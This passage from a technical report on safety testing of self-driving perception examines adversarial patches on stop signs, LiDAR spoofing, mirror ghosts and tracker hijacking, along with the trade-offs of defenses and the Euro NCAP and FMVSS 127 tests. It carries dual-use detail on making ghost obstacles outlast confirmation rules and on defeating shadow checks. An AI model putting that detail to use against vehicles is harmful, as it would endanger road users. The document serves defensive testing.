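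In run A, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames has no effect on safety. The software confirms the obstacle at 1.3 seconds, and confirmation by about 2.8 seconds would have been early enough. The detector finds the obstacle just as often in run B, but the detections are always 1.1 seconds apart, so the software never confirms it.

Runs D and E each have four missed frames. In run E, the car is already braking when they occur. In run D, they delay confirmation from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, and with the obstacle only 20 m away, the software has to confirm it within 0.27 seconds. A tester who has only frame-level data can calculate this deadline and check whether the detections would have met it. This check predicts the outcome of all five runs, while ranking the runs by miss rate puts them in the wrong order.

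### The same attacks at component and system level

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, made this comparison with published attacks on stop signs. Each attack puts a printed pattern on a stop sign to make a camera-based detector miss it. The researchers filmed the altered signs on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, in nine distance bands, and measured how often each detector found the sign. They then ran a driving system in a simulator, ten times at each of three speeds, and deleted detections to match the measured rates. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

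| Detector | Attack | Attack success rate, detector alone | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP₂ | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

According to Wang and colleagues, the attacks failed because the tracker had already detected the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the braking distance was about 15 m. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLO v3 still found the SIB-altered sign in 90.4% of frames, which is more than a tracker needs.

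The component-level scores also make the attack look more effective than it was. The 71.2% is the average miss rate across the nine distance bands, but the average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%. Beyond 20 m, YOLO v2 almost never detected either sign. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The pattern reduced detection only in the last 10 m, from 100% to 90% at 5 to 10 m and from 100% to 58% at 4 to 5 m. For this detector, most of the apparent gap between component and system results therefore comes from counting misses that the attack didn't cause.

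Thirty runs without a violation rule out a violation rate above about 10%, if the runs were independent. The simulation deleted detections at random, so long gaps like those in run B were less likely than they may be on a road. A stop sign is visible throughout the approach, so the result is little evidence of how the vehicle would respond to a child who appears 20 m ahead.

It also does not show that the driving system was robust. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

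Attacks on later modules can also have large effects. *ControlLoc* (2024) describes an attack that hijacks the tracker so that an object seems to move into or out of the car's path. In simulations with Apollo, the attack led to a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average, while runs without it had neither. Moving an object into the path worked in 91.3% of runs. Moving one out worked in 71.3% overall and 65.0% at 40 km/h. The researchers fed the simulation with positions modelled on a tracker they had already hijacked in physical trials, so these rates seem to measure how often a successful hijacking leads to a collision or emergency stop, not how often hijacking succeeds. Separate totals for collisions and emergency stops would also help, because a needless stop on an empty road may harm nobody.

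Studies that measure both component-level and system-level results used to be uncommon. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) surveyed 63 works and found that 90.5% had a component-level evaluation, while only 25.4% had any system-level evaluation.

### Was the collision avoidable?

A system-level test can fail a car for hitting an obstacle that no car could have avoided. Li and colleagues call it false rejection when passing a test requires more than the vehicle's brakes and steering can deliver. They call the opposite error false acceptance, which happens when a car can pass without responding to anything. In their example, the car reaches a green light at constant speed, so a pass doesn't distinguish careful driving from reckless driving.

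To avoid wrongly failing a car, a tester can compare it with a standard set by a search for safe manoeuvres, a formal safety rule or a model of an attentive human driver. In an invented example, a car brakes from 50 km/h but is still moving at 30 km/h when it hits a child who had been hidden by a van 1.6 m from the car's path. Without braking, the car would have hit her 1.2 seconds after she came into view.

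A search works out whether any physically possible manoeuvre would have prevented the collision. If the search starts at exposure, braking at 8 m/s² is enough, because that needs only 0.87 seconds of the window. If it starts half a second later, to allow for delays in the software and brakes, braking alone still ends in an impact at 22 km/h, and only a swerve could prevent it. OnCue's response labels come from a search that starts at exposure.

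A formal safety rule sets its requirements before anyone appears. One such rule could say that the car must always be able to stop for a pedestrian who might be hidden. If she is a distance s from the car's path and moves at a speed u, the highest permitted speed is

v = 2a × (s/u − t)

where a is the deceleration and t the delay. For a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the limit is 33 km/h. The car in the example broke the rule before the child was visible, however well it braked afterwards. But if the rule assumes a child running at 3 m/s, the limit falls to about 2 km/h, and no car could pass a parked van at a useful speed. Another metre between the van and the car's path raises it to 21 km/h.

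A driver model predicts what an attentive person would have done from the same position. If that driver has a delay of 0.75 seconds, the value in UN Regulation No. 157, and brakes at an assumed 6 m/s², the car hits the child at 39 km/h.

| Standard | Result for the reference | Verdict on an impact at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Search from exposure, no delay | No collision | Avoidable, so the car fails |
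| Search by braking alone, 0.5 s delay | 22 km/h | Unavoidable, but the car was slower than it could have been |
| Safety rule, walking pedestrian | Approach at no more than 33 km/h | The car was going too fast |
| Driver model, 0.75 s and 6 m/s² | 39 km/h | The car did better than the human |

The driver model is the most lenient, partly because it takes the 50 km/h approach speed as given and assumes weaker braking than the other two. Raising its braking to 8 m/s² lowers its impact speed to 35 km/h. Its 0.75-second delay comes from rules for automated lane keeping, not from studies of drivers passing parked vans.

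Using one average driver also hides differences between drivers. If half of attentive drivers need 0.5 seconds to react and half need a full second, their impact speeds with brakes of 8 m/s² are 22 and 44 km/h, an average of 33. A car that hits the obstacle at 30 km/h beats that average but does worse than half of all attentive drivers. A report that compares a car with "a human" should therefore give the spread of reaction times and the approach speed it assumes for the human.

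### The Santa Monica collision

The choice of reference driver became a public issue on 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved to its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

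Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed.

| | NTSB, March 2026 | Waymo, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | 17 mph (27 km/h) | About 17 mph |
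| Speed at contact | Not given | Under 6 mph (10 km/h) |
| Attentive human's speed at contact | Not given | About 14 mph (23 km/h) |
| Probable cause | Still under investigation | Pedestrian suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV |

The *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) also lists a speed of 6 mph, but Waymo submitted that report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Waymo's post does not give the human model's reaction time, braking or approach speed, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much they matter. If the robotaxi had a total delay of 0.5 seconds and then braked at 8 m/s², it would have travelled 3.8 m during the delay and 3.2 m while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, so the girl would have come into view about 7 m ahead. The table uses that distance with different drivers, as an illustration rather than a reconstruction of the crash.

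| Driver | Approach speed | Delay | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, from Waymo's figures | 17 mph | 0.5 s | 6 mph |
| Very quick human | 17 mph | 0.6 s | 10 mph |
| Human with the UN model's delay | 17 mph | 0.75 s | 14 mph |
| Slower human | 17 mph | 1.0 s | 17 mph |
| Human who had already slowed down | 13 mph | 0.75 s | No contact |

If both drivers brake equally hard, Waymo's two figures imply that the computer's brakes begin to act about a quarter of a second before the person's. That advantage is believable, so the 14 mph figure isn't implausible. But as the last row shows, the comparison is limited. It measures how fast the drivers react when both start at 17 mph, and doesn't account for whether a careful person would have been driving that fast.

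The US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash on 28 January. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is examining whether the robotaxi kept to speed limits and exercised appropriate caution so near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. According to the NTSB, the limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 m) before it. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The robotaxi was under the limit where it hit the girl, but the NTSB's account does not give its speed inside the school zone.

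The two agencies also describe the scene differently. NHTSA wrote in its opening document that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video, described a queue at a stop sign. A reference driver might slow down more for one than for the other.

In questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, NHTSA asks for video from 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the car's speed, its planned path and the paths it predicted for others. Investigators could use these data to measure the time of exposure, the detection delay and the start of braking, which would settle much of the uncertainty. Until they publish such measurements, the record supports only that the car braked and then collided at less than 17 mph. The exact contact speed and the comparison with a human driver remain Waymo's claims.

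### Composite scores

Companies and benchmark designers often want a single score. Li and colleagues describe one common form, a sum of incidents weighted by severity. Other scores reward good results. The next table uses two formulas to compare four cars over 100 runs; both the formulas and the cars are invented. The first formula is a weighted sum that gives 60% of the score to runs without a collision, 20% to runs in which the time to collision stayed above 2 seconds, and 20% to the share of the route completed. The second gives 75% to the collision result and 25% to the time-to-collision result, then multiplies the total by the share of the route completed.

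| Car | Runs without collision | Runs above 2 s | Route completed | Weighted sum | Multiplied by route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 85% | 98% | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Stops too readily | 99% | 99% | 70% | 93.2 | 69.3 |
| Hasty | 85% | 80% | 100% | 87.0 | 83.8 |
| Never moves | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80.0 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the car that stops too readily first and gives 80 points to a car that never leaves its parking space. Multiplying by the route completed fixes that, but then the hasty car, with 15 collisions, scores well above a car with only one. Every formula involves a trade-off between safety and progress, and whoever sets the weights decides how much each counts.

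The risk of rewarding a stationary car is real. Viswanadha and colleagues required the ego vehicle to move at least 11 m, because Apollo didn't always communicate properly with the simulator. In one set of parking runs, 18 of 52 failed this condition. The researchers list violations of each condition separately, so a reader can find those runs, which a total could have hidden behind good safety results.

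Low progress is also only an indirect sign of needless stops, because a car may brake hard for a ghost obstacle and still complete the route. If every run contains a real obstacle, unnecessary braking never shows up. The test set therefore needs some runs with an empty road and some with a ghost obstacle, and a separate count of hard braking in those runs.

A score can also leave out severity. Each of the ordinary car's six collisions counts the same whether it happens at 10 or 50 km/h, although the car has 25 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. Weighting by severity helps, but the weights are value judgements. If a car loses 50 points for hitting a pedestrian and one point for an unnecessary emergency stop, then 50 such stops count as much as hitting one pedestrian. Someone may want to defend that trade-off, but readers should at least be able to see the weights.

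The differences in the table may also be due to chance. Six collisions in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 2.8% and 12.5%, and one collision in 100 with a rate between about 0.2% and 5.4% (95% Wilson intervals). These ranges overlap, so the five-point difference in collisions between the ordinary car and the one that stops too readily is uncertain, and the 0.2-point difference between their totals is even less certain.

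Both intervals assume independent runs. If the 100 runs are 20 scenes repeated five times, the six collisions could be spread over six scenes, which would mean the car sometimes fails where it usually succeeds. They could also include all five runs of one scene, which would mean there is a scene the car can't handle. Li and colleagues warn that many autopilots give different results when a test is repeated, so one run per scene can't show which of these is happening. A tester should list the collisions by scene, with the number of times each scene was run and the impact speed of each collision.

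## Rejecting ghost obstacles without braking late for real ones

Ghost tests and sudden-obstacle tests need to use the same software version and settings because the same tracker handles both. A child stepping out from behind a van looks much like a ghost in the first few frames, with no tracking history, few LiDAR points and a low confidence score. Software that rejects ghosts by requiring more evidence for new objects will therefore also take longer to accept the child as real.

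Even a small extra delay can cause harm. With a reaction window of 1.5 seconds and a total delay of 0.5 seconds, a car traveling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² stops 1.8 m short of a person in its path. That leaves only 0.13 seconds to spare, little more than one frame at ten frames a second. If a defense adds 0.2 seconds of confirmation delay, the car hits her at about 14 km/h.

### Waiting for repeated detections

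The simplest defense is to ignore an object until the detector has found it several times. This works well against random errors. If a detector reports a false object at a given spot in 5% of frames, independently, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 8,000.

A half-hidden child may also be missing from some frames. If the detector finds her with probability p in each frame, the average number of frames until it has found her n times in a row is

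(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

If the detections don't have to be consecutive, the average is n/p. At ten frames a second, these formulas give the following average times from exposure to confirmation:

| Share of frames in which the detector finds her | Three consecutive detections | Any three detections |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| 90% | 0.27 s | 0.23 s |
| 70% | 0.54 s | 0.33 s |
| 50% | 1.30 s | 0.50 s |

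The consecutive rule takes much longer to confirm a child who is hard to see, because every missed detection resets the count. Testing it only with a fully visible dummy would hide most of the delay.

An attacker who knows the rule will make the ghost last longer. The half-second stereo attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues covers about five frames at this rate, enough to pass a three-frame rule. Adding half a second of delay to outlast the attack would raise the impact speed in the example to about 33 km/h. The researchers found existing defenses ineffective and propose using similarity scores to detect and suppress false distances. Tests of a confirmation rule should include ghosts that last slightly less and slightly more than the time the rule requires.

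### Checking where a new object came from

Other defenses compare each object with earlier frames. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes checking whether an object's motion is physically consistent. *ADoPT* (2023) makes a similar check on the LiDAR points. It focuses on fake objects injected in a single frame, whereas the false lead vehicle specified earlier lasts three seconds.

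A child also appears suddenly, but at the edge of an area the van was hiding, whereas a ghost in the middle of an open lane has no hidden area next to it. A tracker that remembers which areas were hidden could therefore confirm the child quickly and take longer to confirm the ghost. It would also take longer to confirm a real pallet in the open lane if the detector first recognised it at 25 m. An attacker who knew about this check would put the ghost beside the parked van, so a tester should do the same.

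### Requiring sensors to agree

Requiring sensors to agree rejects a ghost that only one of them reports, but it also misses more real objects. Suppose the camera detects the child in 80% of the first frames in which she is visible, and the LiDAR detector in 70%. If their misses are independent, both detect her in 56% of those frames. Adding a radar that detects her in 60% of them and accepting any two of the three raises the figure to 79%. In practice, the misses will overlap because a half-hidden child is hard for every sensor to detect.

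Defenses also add to each other's delays. If the software requires three consecutive frames in which both camera and LiDAR detect her, the 56% figure gives an average delay of 0.97 seconds, nearly two-thirds of the reaction window. A team that measured each defense separately would miss this combined delay.

An attacker can respond to cross-checks between sensors by producing matching false signals in two sensors or by blinding one. Combining data from two sensors also doesn't necessarily check one against the other. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over one lens and the other lens left clean. The combined depth image showed a dense false surface much closer to the camera than the real one. The clean view didn't correct the error because the software calculates depth from both images together. Tests of sensor agreement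 should therefore attack one sensor at a time, then both.

### Looking for LiDAR shadows

A solid object blocks laser pulses, so the LiDAR should record almost no points on the ground behind it. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, check each detected object for such a shadow. The shadow's length is

length = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h its height and H the height of the LiDAR. A child 1.2 m tall, 15 m from a LiDAR mounted at 2 m, should have a shadow 22.5 m long. In the best-performing version, the software examines the lowest 20 cm of this area. It gives more weight to points close behind the object or near the middle of the shadow, and flags the object if the score is too high.

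The researchers made ghosts from the LiDAR points of real cars, pedestrians and cyclists, reducing each set to at most 200 points and placing it 5 to 8 m ahead in recorded scenes. Over 600 scenes, the check flagged 94% of the ghosts and 6.9% of real objects. The wrongly flagged objects had larger ones behind them. The researchers consider these errors less serious because the software will still accept the larger object. But if the wrongly flagged object is a child in the lane and the larger one is a parked car outside it, accepting the car would not make the ego vehicle brake.

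The check's range is a bigger problem. Hau and colleagues put its effective distance at 10 m, because beyond that an attacker who can inject 200 points can also fake the shadow. At 50 km/h, a car needs 19 m to stop, so it would have to brake for the ghost before the check could reliably reject it. The 200-point limit is also out of date for some sensors. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues injected more than 1,000 points at 60 km/h, though only on an older LiDAR.

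An attacker can also exploit the check by adding false points behind a real child so that the software treats her as a ghost. In the *Shadow-Catcher* analysis, a second classifier resisted this attack with up to 200 added points. A tester should include the attack with more than 200.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) instead uses shadows to find real obstacles that an attacker has hidden from the detector. An empty area with no detected object in front of it can reveal such an obstacle. Wet roads could cause false alarms because they can remove ground points.

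Mirror ghosts are harder for physical checks to catch. *Seeing is Deceiving* showed that mirrors create ghosts from the LiDAR's own pulses, so protections such as pulse fingerprinting don't help. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tried three earlier checks on 191 mirror ghosts from the *Seeing is Deceiving* recordings. One was CARLO, which looks for laser beams passing through space that a solid object should block.

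| Check | Ghosts flagged or removed | Real objects flagged or lost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shadow-Catcher*, original test | 94% | 6.9% | Hau and colleagues: recorded scenes, ghosts 5–8 m ahead with up to 200 points |
| *Shadow-Catcher*, mirror test | 68.1% | 100% | Bouferroum and colleagues: recorded ghosts, simulated real vehicles at similar distances |
| CARLO, mirror test | 0 of 191 | 0 of 5,500 | Same study, with boxes drawn tightly around the objects |
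| *ADoPT*, mirror test | 0 of 191 | Not given | Same study, simplified version of the check |
| *MirrorGuard* | 96.3% of ghost points | 21 of 3,296 detections | Same study, nine recordings at about 8 km/h |

In the mirror test, the shadow check flagged a larger share of real vehicles than of ghosts. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers rebuilt the check from its published description and had to compare recorded ghosts with simulated vehicles. None of the other settings they tried separated the two groups.

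### Comparing scans with a nearby vehicle

A second car's LiDAR scans the road from another angle, and a spoofing device aimed at one car's LiDAR may not affect the other's. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues use the second car's scans to detect ghost obstacles. For each obstacle, their software finds the areas that the second LiDAR either detects as occupied or can't scan. If part of the obstacle lies outside those areas, after allowing for measurement noise, the software classifies the obstacle as false. It therefore doesn't reject an obstacle, such as a child, that is hidden from the second car.

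The software keeps an area marked as unsafe only if both cars' scans support it, so it could still miss a running child if the second car's scan arrives late. At 3 m/s, the child moves 0.9 m in 0.3 seconds, perhaps onto a patch of road that was empty in the older scan. An attacker who controls the second car could cause the same error by sending a scan of an empty road. The method assumes at most one attack at a time and, for laser spoofing, only one affected LiDAR.

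The researchers simulated two vehicles in four scenes, one without an attack, one with a ghost and two with a hidden pedestrian. The software classified all four correctly. Four scenes are too few to estimate a detection or false-alarm rate, and none included late or false data from the second car. A tester should add both, along with runs with no other car nearby.

### A paired test with four cells

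To measure a defense's benefits and drawbacks, the tester runs each scene with a real obstacle and with a ghost, each with the defense on and off. The table continues the 50 km/h example for a defense that adds 0.2 seconds of delay. It assumes that the car completes any emergency stop it starts.

| | Defense off | Defense on |
|---|---|---|
| Real child, 1.5 s window | Stops 1.8 m short | Hits her at 14 km/h |
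| Ghost child, lasts 0.15 s | Brakes hard | Does not brake |

The ghost has to appear at the same place and moment as the child and move in the same way. It should also have about as many LiDAR points as the visible part of her body. If the ghost appeared 10 m farther away, the defense might reject it in time only because the car would take longer to reach it. The weather and other traffic should be identical in all four runs.

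Testing with a real obstacle and the defense on matters even when the defense adds no delay, because the defense can change the estimated distance. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* reports that Retinexformer, a network for improving dark images, changed this estimate by 7.8% without any attack. An obstacle 20 m away would appear about 1.6 m farther off. At night, a contrast filter called CLAHE increased the depth error caused by the attack from 32.4% to 37.8%.

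Pairing also helps with the statistics. Suppose that turning the defense on in 100 scenes with a real child changes six stops into collisions and one collision into a stop. If the defense had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about 12.5% of the time. The tester would need more scenes before concluding that the defense increases collisions, but could already examine the six new ones.

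### *MirrorGuard*: four groups of drives, but no sudden pedestrian

Bouferroum and colleagues measured how many mirror ghosts their defense removed and how much real data it lost or delayed. *MirrorGuard* looks for flat, upright, bright surfaces that could be mirrors, then for objects that seem to lie behind them. LiDAR light can't pass through a mirror, so points that appear behind one must be reflections. They are also dim because the light hits the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 80% of the light returns at most 64%. The software usually needs at least four observations to confirm a ghost, then deletes the ghost's points before they reach the detector.

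In the closed-loop simulation, Autoware drove towards a mirror set at one of two angles, with ten drives per group at each angle:

| Group | Drives in which the car stopped |
|---|---|
| No mirror, defense on | 0 of 20 |
| Board without reflection, defense off | 0 of 20 |
| Mirror, defense off | 20 of 20 |
| Mirror, defense on | 0 of 20 |

In extra drives with a car following the ego vehicle, the following car hit it in all five runs with the mirror and no defense, and in none of the other runs.

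This is strong evidence that the defense prevents false braking in this scene. But the four groups don't match the four cells of a paired test, because none has a real obstacle that suddenly comes into view. The researchers did place a pedestrian beside the ghost in simulated LiDAR data, and the defense removed at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's points. They also report that the defense left 99.99% of the 22.9 million real points in the recordings untouched. That is weak evidence about any one person, because the defense removed 483 real points in total, and a pedestrian 10 to 15 m away had only about 207 points in the data used for *Shadow-Catcher*.

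The delay is a greater concern. Most points reached Autoware 0.13 seconds after their scan, but points in suspicious directions took 0.73 seconds. At 30 km/h, a car with the usual half-second delay can stop for a child who appears 1.5 seconds before the car would reach her. With the extra 0.6 seconds, it would hit her at about 14 km/h. The extra delay applies only near possible mirrors, on average to 4.9% of a scan in the real recordings. But that area extends at least four columns of LiDAR points past the edge of a suspected mirror, which is about 0.4 m at a distance of 15 m with this sensor. A child walking out from behind a shiny panel would need about a quarter of a second to cross that strip.

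Most of the added delay may be unnecessary. Without the hold, the share of ghost points removed in the recordings would fall only from 96.3% to 94.9%. A version without the brightness test removed just 79.6% of ghost points in the simulated scenes, yet the car didn't stop in any of ten closed-loop drives with a brighter ghost. That version kept the hold, so the researchers would have to repeat the drives without it to find out whether the car still ignores the ghost. They should also have a child step out beside the mirror.

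### Choosing the threshold

Each setting of a defense is a point on a graph, with the share of ghost runs that cause hard braking on one axis and the share of real obstacles the car hits or fails to detect on the other. Changing the confirmation delay moves that point along a curve. A better defense moves the whole curve towards zero on both axes. Reporting only one setting can make a stricter threshold look like a better defense.

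The best point on the curve depends on how often each error would occur and how much harm it would do:

expected harm = (real obstacles × collision rate × harm per collision) + (ghosts × false-braking rate × harm per false stop)

The next table gives an invented example in which ten children suddenly appear during some period of driving, with reaction windows spread evenly from 1.4 to 2.4 seconds. A collision counts as 100 units of harm and a needless emergency stop as one. The last three columns give the total harm if the car meets 100, 300 or 1,000 ghosts in the same period.

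| Added delay | Children hit | Ghosts causing hard braking | Harm, 100 ghosts | Harm, 300 ghosts | Harm, 1,000 ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | **100** | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 s | 7% | 60% | 130 | **250** | 670 |
| 0.2 s | 17% | 30% | 200 | 260 | **470** |
| 0.3 s | 27% | 25% | 295 | 345 | 520 |
| 0.5 s | 47% | 20% | 490 | 530 | 670 |

The best choice is no added delay when there are few ghosts and a delay of 0.2 seconds when there are 1,000. The calculation works for accidental ghosts, whose frequency a company can measure in its own fleet. An attacker who knows the delay is 0.2 seconds can make each ghost last 0.3 seconds. The false-braking rate could then rise from 30% to nearly 100%, while the car would still hit 17% of the children. A tester should therefore draw a second curve for an attacker who adapts to each setting, within the measured limits of the equipment.

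How often ghosts appear also affects how far the car can trust the shadow check. If one new object in 1,000 were a ghost, 100,000 new objects would include 100 ghosts. At the rates from the original *Shadow-Catcher* test, the check would flag 94 of them and about 6,900 real objects. Nearly 99% of the flagged objects would be real, so the car shouldn't ignore an object just because the check has flagged it.

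### Slowing down before confirmation

The car can brake gently while it checks whether an object is real, rather than ignoring it or braking fully. In the 50 km/h example, if the car brakes at 3 m/s² during the 0.2 seconds of added delay, then at 8 m/s² once it has confirmed the child, it stops 13 cm short of her. If it doesn't brake during the delay, it hits her at 14 km/h because it needs another 0.94 m to stop. Gentle braking shortens the stopping distance by about 1.1 m. Real brakes take time to build up force, which could use up the 13 cm.

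If the object turns out to be a ghost, the car has slowed by only about 2 km/h. *MirrorGuard* could work with a similar response if the software used suspicious points for gentle braking at once and withheld them only from emergency braking.

A slightly lower approach speed can have the same effect. If the child comes into view at the same distance, a car travelling at 48 km/h instead of 50 can stop even with the extra 0.2 seconds. Slowing for the parked van doesn't depend on detecting the child, so a defense against ghost obstacles can't delay it.

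An attacker could exploit gentle braking by creating repeated ghosts. Ten short ghosts in a row could slow the car by about 22 km/h without its braking exceeding the 3 m/s² limit in the earlier test specification. A test of graded braking should therefore include repeated ghosts and record the total speed lost.

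## What safety ratings and regulations test

Automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that brakes if the driver, who remains responsible for the car, reacts too late. An ADS has no driver to back up, so passing an emergency-braking test doesn't show that a vehicle can drive itself. Most fixed tests with sudden obstacles are for driver assistance, while approval of an ADS depends much more on evidence the manufacturer collects.

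### Euro NCAP: a child behind two parked cars

Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that gives new cars up to five stars. The July 2026 version of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* includes a test in which a child dummy emerges from behind two dark parked cars. A small family car is parked next to the child's path, with a small SUV behind it.

In Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the ego vehicle passes 1 m from the SUV, and the child dummy crosses 1 m in front of the family car. The dummy starts 4 m from the point where it would meet the middle of the ego vehicle and accelerates to 5 km/h over 1 m. The protocol describes the child as "running", but this speed is a walking pace.

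The ego vehicle approaches at 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10 km/h, by day and by night. The laboratory times each run so that, without braking, the vehicle would hit the child at a point 25%, 50% or 75% of the way across its front, measured from the side the child comes from. The six speeds and three impact points make 18 combinations by day and 18 by night.

The timing fixes the point of impact, so the child takes about the same time to reach it at every car speed. The next table gives this time for a car 1.8 m wide, measured from when the child passes the line of parked cars. It also gives the impact speed, assuming the same half-second delay and 8 m/s² braking as before.

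| Point of impact | Time available | Car at 40 km/h | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.04 s | 19 km/h | 31 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 50% | 1.37 s | No impact | Stops with nothing to spare | 24 km/h |
| 75% | 1.69 s | No impact | No impact | No impact |

The real windows are slightly longer, because the child's head shows above the family car's bonnet before the body clears it.

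In this test, the car has to hold the set speed to within 1 km/h from the start of the run until one of its systems intervenes. The test therefore measures how well the car reacts, but not whether it would slow down for the parked cars as a careful driver would, and both matter for an ADS.

### From test runs to points

For Euro NCAP, the manufacturer predicts a colour for each of the 36 combinations, from green for no impact to red for the worst results. The laboratory then runs a random selection to check the predictions. Each combination belongs to either a standard range, which carries most of the points, or an extended range.

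Take the car in the table and, to keep the arithmetic short, treat the six daytime speeds at the 50% point as the whole standard range. The manufacturer predicts green for 10 to 50 km/h. At 60 km/h the predicted impact speed is 24 km/h, which is brown (above 20 and up to 30 km/h). Green earns 1 and brown 0.25, and the range is worth one point:

(5 × 1 + 0.25) / 6 × 1.0 = 0.88 points

The laboratory then draws three combinations, say at 20, 40 and 60 km/h. The car stops in the first two. In the third it hits the dummy at 33 km/h, just outside the 18 to 32 km/h that Euro NCAP accepts for a brown prediction, including a 2 km/h tolerance. The manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and both must match the prediction. The car hits the dummy at 27 km/h in one and 34 km/h in the other, so the check fails. The car passed two of the three checks, so it keeps 67% of its score, or 0.59 points.

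After a second failed check, the car would keep 33% if the predictions came from simulations that met Euro NCAP's acceptance criteria, but would get nothing if the manufacturer had claimed them without further evidence.

The extra runs favour an inconsistent car. If it matches the prediction in a share q of runs, the chance that it passes a check is

q + (1 − q) × q²

For q = 80%, this is 93%. If the runs are independent, a car that falls short in one run out of five would pass all three checks about 80% of the time.

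The obstructed-child test also counts for little in the rating. A car that hit the child in every run, day and night, would lose only 2.5 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, including all extras. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, frontal collisions make up 60 of those 100 points, and each star level requires a minimum crash-avoidance score.

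### What Euro NCAP varies and what it keeps out

Some points depend on "robustness layers", which are changes to the standard scene. For example, in the hidden child test, the laboratory may select a dummy that walks at 8 km/h instead of 5. The dummy then covers the distance to the middle of the car in 0.86 seconds instead of 1.37. With this change, the car only has to avoid a red result.

Euro NCAP also describes three changes specific to the hidden child test. The dummy starts 3 m from the impact point instead of 4 m, walks between the two parked cars, or emerges from behind the SUV because the cars have swapped places. The shorter starting distance probably leaves the window almost unchanged, because the child in the example would reach full speed about 10 cm before passing the line of the parked cars. Swapping the cars makes the child harder to detect, because a taller vehicle next to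 the child's path can hide the head for longer.

The laboratory doesn't normally test changes to the parked cars, though. The manufacturer supports its claim with data from real driving, and the Euro NCAP secretariat can request a track test. Real driving data must also cover rain, fog, dirt and low sun. Track tests use a dry road and a plain background, with no highly reflective surfaces in view. These rules make results repeatable, but they also exclude the kind of mirror-like surfaces that produced ghost obstacles in *Seeing is Deceiving*.

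Euro NCAP sets no pass mark for false braking, but it requires some manufacturers to provide evidence. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by more than 35 km/h in a test, its manufacturer must submit a dossier showing that the system is balanced to keep false alarms low in real traffic. Euro NCAP may check this with test scenarios in which the car should not brake.

### FMVSS 127: no contact allowed

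In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, the US federal standard for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles. The standard sets a legal minimum. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can buy and test them.

In the obstructed-pedestrian test, a child dummy emerges from behind parked vehicles on the right at 5 km/h, in daylight. The car travels at 10 to 50 km/h, on course to hit the dummy with the middle of its front. The standard also has tests without an obstruction, in which the dummy crosses in front of the car (with the car travelling at up to 60 km/h), stands in its lane (up to 55 km/h) or walks along the lane (up to 65 km/h). Several of these tests also take place in the dark.

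A car is non-compliant if it touches the dummy in any valid run, even if it slows down first or avoids the dummy in the other runs. A car that succeeds in 80% of runs would have a 67% chance of touching the dummy at least once in five independent runs.

FMVSS 127 also includes a fixed test for unnecessary braking, which Euro NCAP lacks. A car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadwork trenches, and then between two parked cars. It fails if it brakes at least 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) harder than the driver does. The plate reflects radar strongly but doesn't block the road, so this comes close to a standard ghost test without an attacker. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² in response to a ghost would still pass.

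| | Euro NCAP | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10–60 km/h | 10–50 km/h |
| Light | Day and night | Day |
| Point of impact | 25%, 50% and 75% of the width | 50% |
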